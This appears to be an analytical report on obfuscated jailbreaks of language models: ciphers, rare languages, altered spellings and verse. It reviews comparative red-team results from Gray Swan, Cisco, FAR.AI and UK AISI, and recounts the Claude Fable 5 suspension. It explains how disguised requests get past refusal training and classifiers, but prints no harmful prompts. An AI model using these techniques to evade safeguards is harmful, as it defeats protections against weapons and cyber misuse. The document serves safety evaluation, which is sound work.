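# Obfuscated Jailbreaks Across Current Language Models: The Evidence and the Limits of Safety Training

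## What an obfuscated request is and how models learn to refuse

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The companies that build these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. An obfuscated jailbreak gets around the refusal by changing the form of the request in a way the model can still understand. For example, someone rewrites the request in a cipher or in a language with few speakers, and the model gives an answer it would have withheld in plain English. Researchers described this weakness in 2023, in models that are now several generations old. Whether today's models still have it, and whether more training could remove it, depends a good deal on how a model learns its skills and how it separately learns to refuse.

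### Skills first, refusals later

Most of the skills come from pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. The text includes German, computer code, misspelt forum posts, verse, encoded data and worked examples of simple ciphers. The model can only predict all this well by picking up the patterns behind it, so it learns German and word puzzles without anyone deliberately teaching them.

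A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse afterwards, in safety training. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) names the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, some of which contain refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers from their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimization skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, also go through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that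 September, credits this reasoning with helping them follow the company's policies.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that pretraining data is larger and more varied than safety training data. A developer can write refusals for thousands of plainly worded requests and still leave out most of the forms in which the model could understand the same requests.

### What counts as obfuscation

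A jailbreak, broadly, is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do something its developer meant to prevent. Definitions differ on which protections the prompt has to get past. OpenAI describes prompts meant "to circumvent model refusal training", which concerns only the model itself. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks describes prompting a model "to bypass its safeguards", and Anthropic's safeguards include separate programs that monitor the conversation.

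Many jailbreaks leave the request in plain words and change the story around it, by giving the model a role to play or claiming some special authority. Obfuscation works on the request itself. It applies a transformation, a rule that turns one text into another with the same meaning. Take a harmless question, "What is the capital of France?", and move every letter one place forward in the alphabet:

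Xibu jt uif dbqjubm pg Gsbodf?

Moving each letter back restores the question exactly, but a filter searching for the word "capital" would not find it in the shifted text. A model that learned letter shifts in pretraining will answer "Paris", perhaps in the same cipher, while one that didn't will guess or say it cannot read the message. If a model refuses a question in plain English, it may or may not refuse the shifted version, depending on whether safety training tied the refusal to what such requests mean or to how they usually look.

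Letter shifts belong with encodings and ciphers, which replace the whole text using a fixed rule, so a human reader needs the rule or a tool to understand the result. Altered characters, such as misspellings, look-alike symbols and stray punctuation, are a milder change that a person can read with little effort. A request in a rare language is clear to anyone who speaks it, and counts as obfuscated only because safety training probably included so little of that language. Changes of style or format can keep the request in the same language but present it as verse, or place it inside a structured file or a piece of code.

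Published schemes classify obfuscation differently. Wei and colleagues sort it by whether the change is to characters, words or the whole prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues make "encoding and obfuscation" one of seven families of jailbreak and divide it into six subclasses. Five of these fit the classes above fairly well. The sixth consists of short trigger phrases that reliably set off unsafe answers. These phrases are added to a request without changing its original wording, so they fall outside obfuscation as defined here.

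### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations of why jailbreaks work, and later taxonomies still start from them. One, which they called competing objectives, is that models are trained to do several things at once, including follow instructions, continue text plausibly and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. Role play is a typical case, since staying in character may require an answer that refusal training discourages.

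Wei and colleagues trace this failure to the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on whose method GPT-4 built, the quantity was roughly

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text),

where β and γ are positive numbers that set how much each term weighs. Only the reward carries any preference for refusing. The other terms hold the model close to what it was before, which is useful, because without them it would lose much of its general ability. But they also mean that training trades safety against older habits from the start, and a prompt that makes refusal a very unnatural continuation can tip the balance. On this account more data or a larger model would not help much, since the conflict sits in the objective.

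Obfuscation exploits the other failure, mismatched generalization, which occurs when a model's skills extend to inputs that its safety training does not reach. Let C be the set of inputs that the model can understand and S the set on which its safety training takes effect. A harmful request x in plain English lies in both sets, and the model refuses it. Obfuscation replaces x with T(x), which has the same meaning. The jailbreak can work only if T(x) is in C but not in S. If T(x) is outside C, the model cannot understand it and produces nothing useful. If T(x) is in both sets, the model refuses it.

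A model can therefore be safe from a given cipher simply because it reads the cipher badly, and such safety may not last, since C grows as the model gains new skills. Only experiments can show whether S grows with it, though Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone does not guarantee that it will.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues used the two principles to design new jailbreaks, many of which worked on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. This result fits their hypotheses, but a prompt can succeed for reasons its designer did not have in mind. They acknowledged that without access to the inside of either model, they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Their strongest prompts also combined an encoding with appeals to competing objectives, so the success of an attack that includes a cipher does not show that the cipher was responsible. More recently, *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry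 under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) suggests that the mismatch is not limited to refusals. In its experiments, transformed inputs also weakened models' resistance to user pressure and to stereotyped inferences, while the models kept much of their competence.

### Counting successes

Most studies summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. This rate is easy to misread when the requests are obfuscated. Wei and colleagues labelled every reply by hand as harmful, safe or unclear. When they used a letter-shift cipher on GPT-4, only 16 percent of the replies were harmful, but 62 percent were unclear. Among the replies with a definite label, about two in five were harmful. The attack success rate was low more because GPT-4 handled the cipher poorly than because it was cautious.

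The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent and 100 attempts, this is about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a request that has failed ten times may well fail the next ten. Even so, the same model can plausibly get a very low figure or a rather high one depending on how the tester counts. In one of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra, the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n of them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons between models, or between attacks, use unlike quantities and do not support the conclusions drawn from them.

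An attack success rate also doesn't measure how much a technique unlocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, distinguishes narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unblock one specific harmful behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of them. It also has a lesser category, minor jailbreaks, for prompts that only reach requests the safeguards block as a precaution. "Universal" refers to the range of requests, not models, so a jailbreak can be universal on one model and useless on another.

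Obfuscation may well work as a universal jailbreak, because a cipher can encode any sentence equally easily. It may also be hard to fix. Anthropic's draft scale scores a jailbreak on the capability it gives an attacker, its breadth, the effort needed to use it and how easy it is to discover. Assessors can then raise the rating if the technique exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. The ability to read rare languages and odd spellings seems to be such a capability, and developers want their models to have it.

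### The model and what surrounds it

Companies usually add other safeguards around a commercial model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the layers for GPT-6 Astra, starting with the model's own trained refusals. Next, classifiers, separate models that read inputs, outputs or both, block what they classify as harmful. Some of OpenAI's classifiers are activation probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI also looks for misuse after the fact and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Anthropic has a similar arrangement and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks.

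The difference between classifiers and a model's own learned refusals is easiest to see when the same model is released with different safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 with the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with fewer. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on their successors, also describes the later pair as one model with classifiers added for Fable. If an attack failed on Fable but succeeded on Mythos, we would therefore learn about the classifiers, but very little about how the shared model learned to refuse.

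Outside testers can easily mix these up. Anthropic explains that when a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who missed the notice would score the wrong model. Developers' own figures can cause the opposite confusion. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests for Astra on the main model without the production safeguards and notes that they measure only "one layer" of the defence. A failure in these tests therefore does not mean the public product would have given the same answer.

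Whether training alone can fix the weakness is therefore a question about the model's own refusals. Classifiers are trained too, but "training alone" here means training the model that answers. A company could use good classifiers to stop nearly all obfuscated requests from succeeding while the model behind them stayed as easy to fool as before. However, Wei and colleagues observed that a filter less capable than the model it guards may be unable to read an encoding that the model reads well, and they concluded that safety mechanisms may have to be as sophisticated as the model itself.

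### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that language models share a weakness to obfuscation can mean that every model has the weakness, that all have it to the same degree, or that all have it for the same reason.

One clear success is enough to show that a particular model has the weakness, but no number of failed attacks proves that a model lacks it. The claim that every model has it is bolder, since nobody tests them all. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that "Every safeguard used in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks". This admission is notable because it covers Anthropic's own products. But it concerns jailbreaks of every kind, not just obfuscated ones. Anthropic also had a reason to present the problem as common to the industry, because it was disputing a government order over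 a reported jailbreak.

Early evidence on jailbreaks in general already counts against the much stronger claim that models are equally vulnerable. In Wei and colleagues' tests, one role-play prompt drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on three-quarters of the requests and from Claude v1.3 on none. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, but other techniques still worked on it, so which of two models looks more vulnerable can depend on the attack. Obfuscation can also have very little effect. When Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva, a small Italian-English model, attacks that used obfuscation succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations, compared with 7 of 110 with no technique, a difference that chance could easily produce.

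A common reason is the hardest of the three to establish. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Wei and colleagues' two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as still "insufficiently understood". Two models might answer the same encoded request, which both ought to refuse, for different reasons. One may have decoded it without its refusal training taking effect. The other may have detected the harm but complied because something else in the prompt outweighed the refusal. Their attack success rates could be identical, but more safety training on unusual forms of text would probably help the first model a good deal and the second less.

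## Comparative tests: how many current models share the weakness

A tester could measure how many models are vulnerable to obfuscation by giving many models the same harmful requests, both in plain words and in disguise, and comparing the success rates. Few people have done this with current models. The large comparisons of 2026 cover dozens of models, but their designers mostly wanted to rank safeguards against jailbreaks of every kind, so they tend to count ciphers and odd spellings in the same total as role play and false claims of authority.

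Some older studies came closer to that design, but they tested models that developers have since replaced. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan et al., 2023) found that certain ciphers got past GPT-4's refusals almost every time in several categories of harm. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang et al., 2024) reported success with visually disguised words against five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. These results show that the weakness was not limited to one company's models, but they are a poor guide to current ones. In November 2025, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism* (Bisconti et al.) tested 25 models with harmful requests in both plain prose and verse, and the verse succeeded much more often on average.

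### No model at zero

The broadest recent evidence comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of public competitions in which people try to break AI models without knowing which model they are facing. In the round held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or in about 2.8 percent of attempts. Among the 24 models ranked for that round, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra did best, with breaks in 0.3 percent of attempts, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with 11.4 percent.

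Participants occasionally broke even the best model. Their success varied widely, since only 1,179 of them broke any model, and those averaged about 133 breaks each. A skilled attacker is therefore a bigger threat to any of these models than the 2.8 percent average suggests. But participants chose their own methods, so the contest shows that every ranked model can be broken, though not necessarily by obfuscation.

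Gray Swan also runs fixed tests on each new release, using attacks collected in the contests. Its chemical and biological tests cover 54 models and mix single messages with longer conversations. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 1.4 percent on the chemical test and 2.9 percent on the biological one. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, tested a day later, scored 5.7 and 6.2 percent. All four rates are low but above zero, and they differ between these two leading developers by a factor of two to four.

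Cisco, the networking and security company, found the same pattern in slightly older models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, and Cisco also ran conversations in which the attacker could adapt from turn to turn. An attack counted as successful if it met the attacker's goal under Cisco's own labelling rules. Some attacks succeeded against every model. The lowest success rate was 2.19 percent on single prompts, for Claude Opus 4.5, and 7.89 percent in conversation, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Cisco deliberately stocked the prompt collection with attacks known to work well, so these rates probably overstate how often an ordinary attack succeeds.

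### A large gap between developers

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, asked how hard it is to find a jailbreak that works repeatedly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's attacks on four flagship models in July 2026 and the weeks before: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 are ways to frame a request, 21 are additions such as a persona, 17 transform the text or move it into another medium, and six are follow-up messages. The team built 1,000 random combinations of these blocks, and one experienced tester built another 500 by hand.

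The team wrote or collected 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It tested every combination on eight requests per area, then tested those that succeeded on at least half on 24 more. It tested combinations that again succeeded on at least half on all 72. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it then drew harmful answers to at least 75 percent of the requests in an area. An answer counted only if automated graders found it compliant and relevant and it contained at least half of a checklist of harmful content.

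| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

In this test, a model's vulnerability depended more on its developer than on how new it was. Of the 500 combinations that one expert selected, 77 percent worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and none did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. Under random search, Grok 4.5 was more vulnerable than Grok 4.3.

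A model with a zero in the table may still have given harmful answers, because the table would not count a combination that worked on half the requests in every area. GPT-5.6 Sol even answered one of the harmful cyber requests without a jailbreak when the team repeated each request ten times.

The reported costs also measure different things. In its public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI compares $58 with more than $14,000 and describes a spread of over a hundredfold. But $58 is an average, the money spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, while $14,200 is a statistical floor for a search that found nothing. The floor relies on the "rule of three." If n independent trials produce no success, the true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 random combinations, that limit is 0.3 percent. The building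 blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3 percent would be some 300,000 working jailbreaks. The test can't rule out that many, though there is no reason to think they exist. A longer search that also found nothing would have raised the floor without either model getting any safer.

Timm and colleagues also worked out what a thrifty attacker would pay, someone who screens each combination cheaply, stops at the first universal jailbreak and gains nothing from near-duplicates. Roughly,

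cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

On this measure, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The $14,200 floor is about 70 to 140 times the cost for Grok and 24 to 46 times the cost for Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried. It seems safer to say that the gap is large than to rely on any particular multiple.

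Other tests have found gaps of similar size. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on ten commercial models using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Success rates ranged from 2 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 96 percent for a small model from the French company Mistral. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that low-skill attacks on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested.

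### What stopped the attacks

The gap between developers could come from their filters as much as from their safety training. Timm and colleagues sent their 360 requests in plain words and recorded how often the developer's interface rejected a request before the model wrote anything. The interface rejected every request to Claude Fable 5, in all five areas. The model's clean record against jailbreaks may therefore be due largely to its filters.

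OpenAI's interface rejected most of the plain requests to GPT-5.6 Sol about biology and cyber attacks, but at most a fifth of those in the other three areas. Most plain requests about chemical weapons or explosives reached the model, but no combination became a universal jailbreak in those areas. This is better evidence for trained refusals than anything in Fable 5's results, though OpenAI may have had other monitors that stopped harmful answers later.

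Random search failed in biology against the two weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but succeeded against both in every other area. Their developers had evidently put a strong filter on biology. Google's interface rejected nearly all plain biology requests to Gemini but hardly any plain requests in other areas, and Grok's rejected about four in five plain biology requests. Filtering did not guarantee protection, however, since Grok's interface also rejected 39 percent of plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest area to break on the thrifty attacker's measure.

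Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, describes its new Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index launched on 1 December with 56 models. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the firm's own machines without safety classifiers. This setup is realistic, since an attacker would meet the models under the same conditions, but it complicates comparisons. If a closed model beats an open one, the difference could come from its filters, its training or both. A comparison between two open-weight models would show more about the effect of training.

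Cisco's tests come closer to measuring the models themselves, because Conley and Chang describe their results as the behaviour of the base models, not of products with content filters and custom instructions. Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.19 and 64.91 percent of the time, depending on the model. A model's settings also made a difference. Turning on reasoning for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of attacks in conversation from 88.30 to 43.47 percent, so customers who chose the faster setting without reasoning would have had a much less safe product under nearly the same name.

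### Obfuscation inside the totals

None of the headline scores from these tests isolates obfuscation. The Artificial Analysis index combines five evaluations. Four are adapted from public ones, including *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of safeguards against misuse that threatens national security or public safety. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own and tests whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used. The index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Counting answers to harmless requests keeps a model from getting the top score by refusing everything. But if a model refused nearly all plain harmful requests and answered nearly all harmless ones, complying with disguised requests might not lower its overall score very much.

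Gray Swan's chemical and biological scores likewise combine results from all the attacks in the test. A model with a score of 3 percent might be seriously weak only against unusual text, or it might fail occasionally against every kind of attack.

FAR.AI's design is the most promising of the three for separating the effects of individual techniques. Each combination contained at most one transformation because, as Timm and colleagues explain, stacking several tends to produce prompts that the model can't parse. In the random set, the team drew the transformations independently of the other additions, which let it compare the success rates of combinations with and without a given technique. Some techniques raised the success rate, while others made no difference or slightly lowered it. But the public version identifies the techniques only by number, because FAR.AI withholds details that might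 help attackers, so the public figures don't show how much the 17 transformations contributed. FAR.AI shares a fuller version, which may include that information, with developers, governments and established researchers on request.

Cisco treats obfuscation as a separate category. Conley and Chang report that the two categories with the highest success rates on single prompts across all 15 models were direct manipulation of instructions, at 23.68 percent, and "token exploitation", at 22.58 percent. Obfuscation must therefore have had a lower rate than both, which suggests that disguising a request was not the most effective way to attack these models, at least with single prompts from Cisco's collection.

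The boundaries between Cisco's categories are not clear-cut, however. Token exploitation concerns the pieces into which a model splits its text, and may well overlap with altered spellings. When Cisco sorted the same results by prompt template, "Imposter AI" had the highest success rate, at 37.50 percent, followed by "Soft Paraphrase", at 29.21 percent. A paraphrase changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning, so it could count as a very mild obfuscation. If so, a rewording that any reader would understand succeeded more often than many stranger disguises.

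Kumar and colleagues tested a different technique, wrapping requests in layers of fiction, but their clean comparison of plain and altered requests is a useful model. Direct requests succeeded 33.8 percent of the time, and wrapped requests succeeded 86.0 percent of the time. The same comparison for ciphers, rare languages and altered characters, run on current models with the filters off, would show how many models share the weakness far better than another overall ranking.

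### Patches, persistence and graders

Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques they used because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts. A test that copies well-known prompts may therefore make a model look safe when only those prompts have stopped working. But some public prompts keep working on newer models. *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak published for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Scores on public prompts thus depend partly on how diligently a developer keeps up with known attacks, and even a diligent developer could leave the underlying weakness in place.

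Gray Swan partly avoids this problem by keeping its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But its scores cover only a single attempt, whereas real attackers try repeatedly.

The form of the test can also change the ranking. In Cisco's results, the attack success rate rose from 2.74 percent on single prompts to 24.68 percent in conversation for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10 to 73.35 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. For Amazon's Nova Lite, it fell from about 64 percent to 29 percent. The two tests used different prompts, so the number of turns may not explain all of the difference. But the two rates were more than 15 percentage points apart for eight of the 15 models, and a buyer who looked only at single-prompt results could pick the wrong model. Conley and Chang found that role play was the most successful of five conversational strategies, with a success rate of 29.89 percent. None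 of the five relies mainly on disguising text, so the conversation results are weak evidence on obfuscation.

FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance, including the follow-up messages, which stayed the same whatever the model answered. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search for a working prompt by watching how the target responds. Those methods take more resources but can succeed where fixed attacks fail, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have used them on well-defended systems. This omission matters most for the two models with no universal jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to study them closely.

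The automated graders also make mistakes. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and agreed with the graders on 89 percent of them. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of the answers that were not jailbreaks, but they missed 23.6 percent of the real ones. In biology they missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks. If they missed a third of successes evenly across all attacks, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67 percent in biology, below the 75 percent bar.

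The misses can't be quite that even, since the same procedure found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is somewhat less certain than it first seems. Missed successes are less likely to explain the clean records of Anthropic and OpenAI. The staff read 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after rechecking the disputed cases, found no real jailbreaks. Those were earlier models, but if the grader had overlooked many successes, the staff should have found some.

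Cisco took its labels from an existing process and did not recheck them. Conley and Chang advise readers to treat their rates as results under that labeling process, not as true rates of harm. Even a careful grader may not know whether an answer is correct. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that the chemistry or the code would work.

Many of the testers also have something to sell. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the firm's new contest offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading models. Cisco sells security products, and Kumar and colleagues work at Enkrypt AI, another security company. Cisco and Gray Swan supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with its index, and two of the partners who developed it, NVIDIA and Microsoft, also make their own models. A company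 that sells protection benefits if unprotected models look fragile, which is a reason to be wary of high overall success rates and of attacks selected because they work. The differences between models are less suspect, since a security firm has no obvious interest in making Claude look safer than Grok. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found the same broad split.

### How general the weakness is

The results of these tests can't be combined into a single ranking because the testers define a break differently. One counts a single harmful answer, and another requires success on three-quarters of an area. Anthropic notes that there is also no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's zero therefore don't show which model is safer.

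There is strong evidence that models across the industry are vulnerable to jailbreaks of some kind. Models from every large developer have failed under some technique, and every ranked model in the contests and in Cisco's tests failed at least once. The evidence is weaker for obfuscation specifically. The older studies and the comparison of prose with verse show that changing a request's form has worked on models from many companies, but the published results of the biggest 2026 tests don't show how many of the newest models still fail against obfuscation alone.

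FAR.AI's results don't contradict the general case, because a model can fail occasionally without being open to an easy, reusable attack. They do count against the idea that all developers are equally helpless. Two companies had blocked attacks that worked hundreds of times on their competitors' models, which Timm and colleagues credit to more than a year of work on layered defences. But layered defences include filters, and Fable 5's filters stopped even the plain requests. A skilled attacker would probably switch to one of the weaker models, so those matter most for public safety. The strongest models matter more for learning whether training can make refusals hold when a request changes form, but their filters hide most of what a researcher would want to see.

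## Expert red-teaming and incidents in deployed systems

Benchmarks and contests send large numbers of prompts to many models and count the failures. A red-teamer, a tester who acts as an attacker, usually tests one product at a time, including its filters, and keeps changing the attack until something works or time runs out. Red-teaming produces less numerical data than a benchmark, but it is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

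The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, red-teams the safeguards of leading AI companies in partnership with them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of its work and models released up to October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

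### From minutes to hours

FAR.AI estimated the cost of an attack in dollars, while the institute measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its main example compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert attacked both with requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Finding a universal jailbreak took ten minutes on the older system and more than seven hours on the newer one, about forty times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

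The two times measure different work. On the older system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. On the newer system, the expert had to invent an attack. If someone published that attack, the next person might also need only minutes, until the developer fixed it. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from how well each developer had kept up with known attacks. This is still an improvement for the public, because most attackers rely on what others have found, and UK AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer than seven hours.

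Two searches are also very few. Suppose that an expert's chance of finding a break is the same in every minute of searching. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the search on one lasts at least r times as long as the search on the other, named in advance, is

1 / (1 + r).

Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, and with r at 42 the chance is about 2.3 percent. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the true size of the gap is very uncertain. Under the same assumption, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. The assumption is crude because real experts learn as they go, but it gives some idea of how little we can conclude from a single pair of tests. The institute also reports that the expert time needed is increasing for certain models and categories of request, a finding that presumably rests on more than these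 two tests.

### Uneven protection

Basic, widely available jailbreaks broke some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. UK AISI attributes the difference mostly to how much effort each company had put into its defences and which products it had chosen to protect with the best ones. Experts also needed much more time to break the same model on biological misuse than on other subjects, and some harmful requests got an answer without any jailbreak.

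A model that can read a cipher can read it on any topic, so if a disguise fails more often on biology, the model's reading ability is probably not the reason. The institute points out that some monitoring models cover only one category of harmful request, which would produce this pattern. A developer could also have given biology more attention in safety training, and the institute's timings fit either explanation.

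The improvement over time is also hard to attribute to any one cause, because companies changed several things at once. The institute credits new safety-training methods such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The extra hours are therefore weak evidence that the model itself got better at refusing disguised requests.

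Open-weight models are much easier to attack. Basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals, the attacker can turn off any separate monitors, and the developer can't patch a copy it no longer hosts. Attackers therefore have little need for a cipher. The institute found that jailbreaking these models took about as long as jailbreaking the less well defended closed ones.

The institute found no strong evidence that more capable models are harder to fool. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. The relationship could be quite different for ciphers alone.

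UK AISI raises the possibility that a more capable system could even be easier to attack, if it can read an encoding that its monitoring model can't. Wei and colleagues pointed out the same gap in 2023. UK AISI does not sort its own jailbreaks by technique, so its results don't show how many relied on obfuscation.

Direct evidence of obfuscation in deployed products is more scattered. Some submissions to bug bounties, programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, have used ciphers. A report in August 2026 described encrypted web content getting past safeguards in Grok and Gemini. Such cases show that a disguise worked, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people who report a break seldom list all their failed attempts, and the developer may have fixed the problem before the report is read.

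### Searches that find nothing

Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5 contrasts with the institute's record of breaking everything it tested. In the weeks before the model's release in June 2026, the institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and this was still true at the end of June.

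Anthropic's thousands of hours are not comparable with the institute's seven. Anthropic added up the time of many people with different skills, some of whom may have duplicated each other's work. It was also searching for a jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities, whereas the institute's search concerned biology. The safest conclusion is that Fable 5 had no universal cyber jailbreak that was easy for those testers to find. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find one.

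An unsuccessful search for jailbreaks needs cautious reading. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the FAR.AI researchers, mentions a jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. The two findings are consistent because FAR.AI used fixed attacks that could not adapt to the model's answers.

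### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 came out, a reported jailbreak led the US government to intervene. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Outside accounts explain some of the reasoning. *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, describes a report that Amazon had reportedly shared with the administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. It also says the White House was worried about China's access to the model. *Suspending Fable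 5 access*, an online account citing the news site Axios, adds that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

These accounts describe a jailbreak of Mythos, while Anthropic describes a bypass of Fable. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because the two products share an underlying model, and someone who completely defeated Fable's extra safeguards would have something close to Mythos. The main dispute was whether Amazon's researchers had come anywhere near doing that.

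Anthropic describes the reported bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The request was not obfuscated. The difficulty was judging its purpose, because a programmer securing a product and a criminal looking for a way in could both ask for the same review. A filter that could decode every cipher would still have had this difficulty. The case is therefore not evidence of how common obfuscation is, but it does bear on how seriously to take a weakness that every company's products share.

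Anthropic's first argument was that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would stop essentially all new releases by the leading developers, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. This is persuasive against a rule that treats all models alike, but less so against a rule for models with exceptional abilities. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, so a government could reasonably accept a small gap in the safeguards around an ordinary model but not around Mythos 5.

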